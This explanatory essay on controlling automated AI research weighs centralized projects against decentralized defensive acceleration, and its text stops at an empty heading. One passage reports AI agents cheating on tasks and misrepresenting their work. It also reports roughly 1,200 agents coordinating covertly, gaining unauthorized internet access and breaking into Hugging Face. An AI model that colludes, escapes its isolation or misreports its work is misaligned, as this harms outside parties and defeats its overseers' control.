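# Control over Automated Research: Concentrated Steering or Wide Access

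## Automated researchers and the choice of which technology comes first

An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks, from running experiments to whole projects, with little human help. The companies that build the most capable AI models already use such systems in their laboratories. As the systems improve, the research capacity of a company or government, meaning how much research it can have done, depends less on how many scientists it employs and more on the quality of its models and the computing power it can run them on. Scientists take years to train and rarely change fields, but the owner of many automated researchers could reassign them to a new problem with an instruction, and so could influence which technologies people get first.

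The order in which technologies are developed matters because some protect against others. A vaccine that is ready before a new virus spreads will save people who would die if it arrived two years later. Policy researchers call deliberately developing protective technologies first "differential technological development", and they wrote about it long before AI systems could do research.

### Changing the order of inventions

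The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if a technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it. With some technologies, such as destructive microscopic robots that copy themselves, a single breach of a ban could end humanity. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies are developed, and possibly in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological warfare agents for as long as possible. How much of this is in our power, he added, "depends on how we define 'we'", and much of the present dispute is about who that "we" is.

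Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, connects the proposal to Bostrom's later conjecture that as long as research continues at all, people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can provide. If that is even roughly right, nobody can prevent a dangerous technology forever, but the order in which technologies arrive is not fixed. For example, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, the New World would have escaped its great epidemics.

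Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), including Sandberg, brought the idea to research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. Their model is low-emission energy, which governments have pushed forward to displace fossil fuels. They suggest looking across a portfolio of technologies for chances to reduce a specific risk by changing relative timing. This requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and someone to speed it up or delay it, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They also became more modest about the idea. In the first version they presented it as a "principle", but in the revised version they call it a "consideration" in the title and describe it as one lens among several in the abstract. They also held in the first version that the approach can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

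Some protective technologies change the risky technology itself, like the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Others, such as seat belts, reduce the damage from the risky technology without changing it. Substitutes, such as solar power, do the same job as the risky technology with less risk.

Vaccine platforms and gain-of-function research show why the order matters. A vaccine platform is a delivery method, such as RNA, that manufacturers can reload with the genetic instructions for a new target instead of developing each vaccine from scratch. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or acquires other dangerous properties, and the same skills could give an attacker an engineered virus. If the platform, the factories and a broad vaccine against the virus's whole family come first, an outbreak starts in a population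 whose defence is ready or nearly ready. If the virus comes first, people die while laboratories and factories catch up. Both technologies eventually exist in either case, and the policy aims only to reduce the time when the threat exists without the protection.

Some protective technologies can also be dangerous. For example, some researchers have proposed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, carried by a live virus, which have their own risks. Sandberg again suggests a substitute, arguing that non-viral delivery could achieve the same goal more safely.

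### Speeding up and holding back

The vaccine platform can be developed before the engineered virus by putting more research into the protective technology (speeding up) or by keeping capable actors from doing the dangerous research for a time (holding back). Steering research capacity can involve either or both, but they require very different powers.

Sandberg prefers speeding up a field to slowing one down, where possible. He observes that new money for a field generates excitement while a threat to cut its funding meets resistance, and that one willing funder may be enough to start. The effects can be large. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number shipped. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, though each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.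 Money works best on neglected problems where researchers only have to improve an existing technical core. It does less where the protective technology needs entirely new tools, or where every gain for one field is a loss for another whose members will resist.

Attempts to hold back a technology have a mixed record. States agreed in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. The American attempt in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption largely failed, because code crosses borders easily. Sandberg reviewed many such cases and found that none of the bans was completely effective. He concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people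 can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties have a say.

However, a delay only has to last until the protection is in place, and how much leakage is tolerable depends on the hazard. Bostrom thought imperfect regulation might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. For self-copying robots, he described much harsher measures: temporary limits on the underlying technology, thorough monitoring, and, if persuasion failed, force against states that refused to join.

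A laboratory needs research capacity and the will to use it for vaccines if it is to speed up their development. Anyone who wants to slow the development of engineered pathogens needs some power over everyone else who can make them, and cheap automated research may increase the number of people who can.

### What automated researchers can do in late 2026

Most of the evidence concerns AI research, because AI companies have automated that work first. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems now take part in every stage, most heavily in writing code.

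*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects AI companies' accounts of how much they use AI in their own work. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. OpenAI describes AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google describes it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. These accounts are self-reported, and several of the article's authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the reporting incomplete and uneven, and ask governments to consider requiring a standard format. A high share of AI-written code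 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since success at coding benchmarks does not always make work faster.

Owning automated researchers does not guarantee control over what they do. The same article reports that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at the company can complete in hours or days. In the most serious case it lists, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents (AI systems that act over many steps on their own) to work on cybersecurity evaluations in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

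In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) independently tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one agent assigned to each question. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

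The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced finished manuscripts. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the research was poor, and the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started from sensible hypotheses, close to the human authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. When automated reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats rather than changing direction. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

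Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions themselves. The team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and the team plans to test newer Anthropic models too, so the result applies to the summer of 2026 and may not hold for long. In a tentative extrapolation by Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI systems can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions. If most of it consists of improving well-defined measures, which agents already do well, then weak judgment about what to investigate would slow automation much less than the two papers' rejections suggest.

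Chan and colleagues estimate that if automated researchers reached expert level, the computing power available to a single developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research problems, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily output by that average gives 20 million researchers. If a working day takes ten times more or fewer tokens, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers today.

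The estimate depends on the ability that the agents in the NeurIPS test lacked. It assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as present ones, and that all of the company's token output would go to research, leaving none for customers. Also, 20 million copies would do less than 20 million times the work of one, because researchers duplicate each other's efforts and some problems have to be solved in sequence. Even after a heavy discount for all this, the number would be far larger than anything in the history of science.

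The workforce might also improve itself. Chan and colleagues model the quality of AI software, A, assuming that AI does all the research and that research labour grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures the return on extra labour and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, progress accelerates. Historical estimates for three subfields of AI put r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If A initially doubled in 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. But in two of the three subfields the 90 per cent interval for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

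The effect on vaccines is less clear. An AI agent can test a software change within minutes, but biology often depends on physical experiments, which are slower, noisier and more expensive. Because some research is easier to automate, automation may change the order in which technologies arrive even if nobody tries to change it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives one example where this could help and one where it could hurt. If forecasting attacks turns out to be easier to automate than designing weapons, defenders gain. But research on making AI safe may be harder to accelerate than research on making it more capable, because safety is harder to measure, especially when a system hides its misbehaviour.

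### What people can concentrate or spread

Proposals to centralize or open up AI often fail to distinguish between building frontier models and holding their weights, which different parties can do. Building a frontier model requires very large amounts of computing power. The weights are the trained parameters that make up a finished model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model and alter it, including any safeguards its developer put in. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them.

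Many more people can use a model as a service. They send it tasks over the internet while the developer keeps the weights and can refuse a request or close an account. In the NeurIPS test, for example, a team led from Princeton University bought several days of automated research from Anthropic without ever possessing the model.

The findings can spread further still, to people who have never used an AI system. A published vaccine design helps these people, and they could also use a published method for making a virus more dangerous. Findings can also reach people nobody had in mind. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to shape surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. Sandberg recounts that American engineers translated his book and used it in their stealth bomber project.

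A company could keep its weights secret, rent the model to the public and publish every protective discovery it makes. Or it could use its best model only internally and keep the resulting discoveries secret. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their most advanced research systems internally first, and that much automation could happen there without outsiders seeing it.

The two aims seem to need opposite arrangements. Holding back dangerous research looks feasible only if few actors can do such research. Those few would then control most of the world's research capacity, and perhaps have enough power to do as they liked with everyone else. If many actors have the capacity, no small group can use it to rule, but nobody can make the others delay dangerous research until the vaccine is ready.

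Centralizers want one project, or a few closely supervised ones, to control frontier AI and the research it does. Defensive accelerationists want to build defences that need no central authority. They follow d/acc (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), a programme by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Power distributors hold that spreading access to AI matters most, because it prevents a few people from ruling the rest.

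## The case for keeping research capacity in few hands

The argument for keeping research capacity in few hands has four steps. Some discoveries could let a small group kill millions of people. Automated researchers bring such discoveries closer and put them within reach of more people. If many actors can do the dangerous research, restraint by most of them won't prevent the harm if even one goes ahead. Therefore only a few actors, or perhaps one, should have the capacity to do it. The first three steps are plausible for at least some technologies, but the last is much harder to establish.

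### The urn of inventions

The first step comes largely from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

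Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, and the explanation would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Police could have confiscated some glass and batteries, but not all of them.

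Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something forbidden. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly.

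A technology can be a black ball even if it is too expensive for individuals. It might give a great power a strong reason to attack first, or give billions of people a reason to take small actions that together ruin the climate. An experiment might also carry a hidden risk that even careful and well-coordinated scientists would miss. But centralizers rely mainly on cases like the glass-and-battery bomb, where the danger grows with the number of people who have the technology.

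The more damage one use of a technology does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear device in a year, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, he expects civilization to fall within a few years. He supposes that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because we do not know whether disaster would take thousands of such people or only one. By the same reasoning, it seems that halving the number of people with access to a dangerous technology would help very little, which gives centralizers a reason to limit it to a handful of actors rather than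 modestly reduce access.

### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom thinks restricting technology would be of limited help if the hypothesis is true. Stopping all development would itself be a catastrophe. Differential technological development can gain time, but it does not solve a lasting problem, in which protection is much harder to develop than the weapon or attackers keep the advantage once both technologies are mature. Even a laboratory that put all its research capacity into defence against such a weapon could fail.

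His more general solutions are surveillance and global governance. To stop individuals, states would have to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they arrived and pass suspicious ones to human officers. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. States would need the system ready beforehand, because someone might use a dangerous publication within days or hours of its release.

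Surveillance at home does not help if another state refuses to do the same. Bostrom argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls, including a well-governed state that refused them because its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Only a strong form of global governance could reliably force an unwilling state to comply.

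Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The possibility that it is true gives us a reason to want surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not recommend building them, and he leaves others to weigh that reason against the dangers, which he describes only briefly. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently.

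He also does not argue for having few researchers. He thinks science could safely continue with enough policing and global governance. He does discuss narrower limits on access, such as having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. Centralizers go further by proposing to control research capacity itself, and their reasons have to come from what automated researchers would change.

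### What automated researchers add

Bostrom observes that a dangerous technology may at first need special equipment and skill, so that for some years only people in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. During those years, closer screening of those people would reduce the risk, and governments could prepare other protections. Automated researchers could shorten this period by supplying the skill and by searching for a simpler method that an average person can follow. If Chan and colleagues are right that one developer could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, the search might not take long.

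Pathogens are what make the first step of the argument so frightening, but the second step is stronger for cyberattacks than for pathogens, because biology still depends on materials and physical experiments.

Automated research also gives those who favour central control a convenient place to intervene. Common materials such as glass and batteries are hard to control, but the most capable AI models need enormous data centres, and only a few companies train them. Sandberg's review of past bans found that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure. Whoever controls the data centres could refuse dangerous work in biology, chemistry and computing at once, without placing individuals under constant surveillance. This advantage disappears for any open-weight model that can run on ordinary hardware and is good enough to do the dangerous research.

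The third step, that one refusal defeats everyone else's restraint, also depends on the technology. A government that limits emissions can tolerate a few violators, because the damage builds up slowly and the police can find them afterwards. But a single person who evades controls on dangerous pathogens can start a pandemic.

Even two actors may be too many if neither trusts the other. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues' calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that another ten years of study could have settled the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have tested the bomb anyway. Although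 both sides could be competent and want to avoid disaster, reducing the number of actors to two would not have made it safe for either to stop.

### Whether more projects mean more draws

Some centralizers apply the urn analogy to AI itself. They treat each project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, as a draw from an urn of possible systems, only some of which people can control. If one uncontrollable system is enough to cause a catastrophe, each additional project increases the risk. For example, if each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, five projects would carry a combined risk of about 23 per cent.

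The argument depends on the other projects being unable to contain the bad system. If their AI systems could detect and stop it, a second or third project might make the world safer. The argument also depends on the chance of a mistake staying the same from one project to the next. Opponents reply that if one competent project finds a reliable method of controlling its systems and shares it, later projects become safer, and that several projects trying different methods may be more likely to find one that works. However, this helps only if the competent project finds its method before a careless one fails, and if the others are willing to spend time on that method while they compete.

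It is also unclear what counts as a draw from the urn. A single project might train many models and run millions of copies of each, so merging five companies would not necessarily reduce the number of risky experiments. Expertise and government control do not rule out large errors either. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. They had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. As Bostrom recounts, the fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The urn argument is therefore strongest if having one project lets its managers go more slowly, since the number of organizations matters less than how careful each can be.

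### Who would build, and what they could steer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States government would have to take charge of building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. He wanted the American project to stay well ahead of China's so that it could give up some of its lead to work on safety. The project's managers could steer their own research, but they could hold back a rival only by outpacing it or by using the power their lead gave them.

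In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a closed multinational consortium. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. The consortium could hold back general-purpose automated researchers everywhere while leaving much other research alone.

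The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more detailed design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global communications satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries that the semiconductor supply chain depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Non-member countries that also agreed to stop training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access, a share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

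MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI. This would give its managers time to slow down when AI begins to improve itself rapidly, and he thinks pauses of only a few months could help a great deal. The managers could also speed up uses of AI that have less economic or military value and would otherwise wait, and ban especially dangerous uses. His draft treaty requires that models be unable to help rogue actors develop novel bioweapons. It also asks for AI that improves people's reasoning and ability to cooperate.

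The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, which determines votes, so it could make most decisions alone because they would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, including what values and rules the AI should follow, whether to release the weights, and how to deploy the models, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. The United States could block these decisions but could not force them through. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include the choice of research projects, so in practice the American government might decide whether the automated researchers worked on vaccines or on weapons.

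MacAskill's plan is meant to prevent the United States from taking over. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology permits, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. MacAskill calls his support tentative, and his main worries are the plan's unusual form, slow or bad decisions by a bureaucracy, and the concentration of power.

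A companion abstract in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues for a more selective monopoly, in which an international project would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while promoting AI that helps with forecasting or ethical deliberation. This resembles differential technological development applied to AI itself. It might also reduce the incentive to race, and companies might support it because they could keep selling the helpful systems. But the author is unsure whether it is technically feasible. One difficulty is that a model that is good at designing experiments and writing code for epidemiologists may be good at doing the same for AI researchers.

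*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to run an AGI project under the direct control of the United States government, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might stop outside competitors without nationalizing them. The Defense Production Act could let it take over the supply of computing power they need, although lawyers dispute how much the act allows. She warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

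Her most important safeguard is a board of technical experts that Congress would give binding authority. The board could stop the project from training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. Either staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. For urgent warnings, she suggests something like American intelligence's CRITIC system, which in its first year cut the time needed to get critical information to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

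The project would also need a plan for automated research. The board would set firm limits on how much authority AI systems could have, and human oversight would have to increase as the systems sped up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to prepare detailed research agendas so that it uses automated researchers to make AI safer, and not just more capable. These agendas would steer AI research by speeding up work on safety. The board could also hold research back by refusing a training run, but only inside the project. To restrain other countries, she proposes a separate effort to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, such as controls built into AI chips.

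### Restraint without a single project

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios, wants to begin with that kind of agreement. In *AI 2040* (2026), the group recommends "Plan A", under which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but it does not predict that governments will follow the plan. Each country would regulate its own companies, and there would be no single global regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group.

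Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how two governments that distrust each other could keep research capacity in few hands. Alexander is a blogger who wrote some of the Plan A scenario's text and strongly supports it. Only a few companies design the chips that AI needs and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could jointly control the supply. They would then trace the existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side could inspect what the other was running. The group behind the scenario estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress.

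Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models and selling them worldwide, but no model could exceed a capability ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would hold the ceiling at roughly the level of top human geniuses and spend about ten years using those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The same systems would cure diseases and drive very fast economic growth. Because someone could also use a technology that cures cancer to make a bioweapon, governments would confine AI-dependent growth to heavily monitored special zones.

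Plan A thus spreads the building and selling of AI among many companies, while two governments decide how capable it can become. Other countries would have little real say. The plan also allows only a limited delay, because the agreement might collapse, as arms-control treaties have, and hidden projects would gradually catch up. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on the sort of hardware a university has, and inspectors could no longer find it all.

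The last danger led to a dispute over whether to publish research, because Plan A would make AI algorithms public while restricting large data centres. In the online discussion of AI 2040, one critic argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to limit such knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and to have Chinese and American officials permanently present in each other's laboratories. Another participant asked what would happen once both governments knew of such an algorithm. Each could run it secretly, and neither could be sure that the other was not doing so, which would give both a reason to cheat. Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter secrecy if there were enough political will and a way to limit the harm from restricting speech, which would make it harder for the public to judge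 whether AI was safe.

### From stopping others to building alone

If the first three steps are right, somebody must be able to stop everyone who could do the most dangerous research. That doesn't mean the same body should build the most capable AI, just as an inspector can close a data centre without owning one. The two roles can be separate, at least in theory, as they are in Plan A, and a complete ban on frontier training would not need a builder.

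Centralizers can answer that a ban will never cover everyone, and that a project with a long lead can pause without being overtaken. This is why MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise undertake. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner but thinks the extra control is worth it. But trying to gain such a lead could provoke the race the project was meant to prevent. MacAskill himself suggests that other countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States tried to build AGI alone. And the pause he hopes for may last only months, which could be enough to test an AI model but not to build vaccine factories.

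A second reason to build is that holding back only gives people time, and somebody has to use that time to develop the protection. A project with its own automated researchers could start on this immediately. However, a government can also pay other laboratories to do the work, and several companies working below a common ceiling could supply the systems. The case for a single builder is stronger when the defence needs a capability too dangerous to share. For example, the AI system that is best at finding software flaws for engineers to repair is also the best at finding flaws to attack. There may be good reason to let a trusted group use it first, but that group needs only early access to a finished model, for long enough to make the repairs, not a lasting monopoly on research.

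The closest precedent is not reassuring, because the American government failed to turn its short monopoly on the atomic bomb into lasting restraint. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. As Bostrom recounts, they kept working after Germany's defeat. After the war, many of them wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then the decisions were no longer theirs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war. Its spies had helped, though it would probably have succeeded within another year or two without them.

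The stakes would be higher with AI. According to one of the Forethought abstracts, if progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. Its managers might use that position to develop defenses before the threats they protect against, but nobody else could make them. MacAskill's shared switches and divided weights are meant to address this, but they work only if several founding governments remain independent enough to use them against the strongest member.

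## The case for building defences that need no central authority

Defensive accelerationists share the centralizers' fear that some technologies will make it much easier to do harm. They propose to make people harder to hurt, so that it matters less who has the technology. If laboratories develop vaccines, air filters and secure software early, and people everywhere use them, protection will be in place before the dangerous technologies arrive, without anyone stopping anyone else's research. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) traces the basic idea to the literature on differential technological development, including the paper by Sandbrink and colleagues. He adds the condition that the defences should work without large central institutions.

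Buterin wants defences that need no central authority because he distrusts concentrated power. He complained of seeing far too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they would use it wisely. He wrote this shortly after OpenAI's board tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five people had acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves until employees threatened to resign.

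Buterin had also run polls on three platforms, asking whether people would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay for a technology too dangerous to release to everyone. Respondents overwhelmingly chose the delay, whoever the monopolist was. The followers of a cryptocurrency founder are an unusual sample. The result also made Buterin uneasy, because he thinks people underestimate how much is lost in a decade without a new technology.

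### Mountains, steppes and castles

The core claim of *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) is that easy defence keeps decentralized societies stable. When defence is hard, the paper argues, the likely result is a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. A small community that cannot protect itself has to find a protector, who can then set the terms.

Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He attributes some of its survival to good political strategy, but much of it to mountains that make the country hard to invade. The highland peoples of Zomia, a region of Southeast Asia, also stayed independent of states largely because of their terrain. He sees the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppes, where attack was easy. He wants technology to give everyone the kind of protection that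 mountains gave the Swiss.

These few chosen cases can't separate the effect of terrain from everything else that shaped those societies. Buterin also mentions a case that complicates the claim. He does not want defence like that of medieval lords and their castles. A castle was excellent defensive technology, but the peasants outside depended on the lord who owned it. Defence therefore spreads power only if ordinary people or small communities can own it. A vaccine recipe that any hospital can follow meets that test, unlike an equally protective vaccine that one company can withhold.

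Buterin's second reason for preferring defence came from helping to run a funding scheme for public software projects. Some of the largest payments went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. He proposed letting people pay to reduce or increase a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. Buterin concluded that groups without a central authority are bad at agreeing whom to punish, which is why even very democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a board.

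Good defences reduce how often anyone has to decide whom to stop. If the internet is more secure, governments have less reason to pursue individual hackers across borders, and if vaccines arrive faster, they have less reason to go after people who spread a disease. Holding back dangerous research, by contrast, requires many such decisions. If Buterin is right that a decentralized society will make them badly, that society has a particular reason to rely on speeding up defences.

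### Why each part of the name matters

Buterin explains the programme by describing what happens without one of its parts. Supporters of decentralized AI who neglect defence may prevent a dictatorship by the particular group they fear. But if attack remains easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone becoming everyone's protector and staying in power permanently. Decentralization alone also does nothing to stop AI systems from taking power from humans in general.

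Without "acceleration", the programme would protect people by slowing technology or economic growth. Buterin objects that growth has done enormous good, and that anyone who finds a deniable way to cheat on a slowdown will get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work in some areas, citing nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, but does not think it can work forever.

Dropping "decentralized" would leave something close to the centralizers' programme. He objects that the centre is often the source of risk, and cites Covid as evidence. Research funded by several governments to make viruses more dangerous may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccination led to a political backlash that he thinks could last for decades.

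Nobody has settled where the Covid virus came from, so the first example shows only what a government programme could do. The second is stronger because it describes a mistake that centralization makes worse. When many countries take their advice from one body, they can all make its error at once. However, the Covid examples don't show that local authorities would have done better. Laboratories can be careless without a central government behind them, and the more laboratories there are, the more places an accident can happen.

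### Putting the defence first

Buterin sorts defences into four areas. Two concern the physical world: infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, and protection against disease. The other two concern information. Reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is in "cyber-defence", as when someone empties another person's account, but they often can't in "info-defence", which covers misinformation and manipulation.

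Biology shows most clearly how speeding up could change the order in which technologies arrive. Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Scientists sequence it, and within a day people can update pocket air testers to detect it. Open-source vaccine instructions, which any modern medical facility can follow, are due within weeks. Most people rely on the air filters already running in their buildings. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when a tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive, and the disease disappears within two months. The filters work against new pathogens, so nobody needs to know in advance who might release a virus or what it will be.

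Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, supposes as a rough estimate that cleaner air reduces the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he says would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

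The calculation assumes that the three measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them. But people who already breathe filtered air at work may gain less from an early warning, and many people will live in buildings that nobody has refitted. An attacker could also design a virus to be more contagious than measles. Even an incomplete defence can be useful, though. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an attacker who already has a lot to lose.

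These defences need funding, and Buterin accepts that avoiding central points of control makes it harder to run a profitable business. Most of the leading projects in vaccines and medical hardware are proprietary. Some private money is available for defensive companies. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization which interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a start-up programme that pays founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

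Buterin wants public funding without a central planner for projects that can't become businesses. He is trying a method called deep funding, in which jurors answer specific questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to outcome C, and by how much. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates the answers to questions the jurors never see. The combination of models that agrees best with the jurors gets the most weight in the final result. He hopes this will avoid the faults of earlier schemes, which turned into popularity contests or favoured friends of the people handing out the money.

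Deep funding is a partial answer to Bostrom's question about who "we" are when we choose which technologies come first. Many donors and jurors would steer research together, and none of them could forbid anything. But they could only fund defences, so a company or government with far more automated researchers could continue dangerous work while the donors paid for vaccines.

### An emergency cut in computing power

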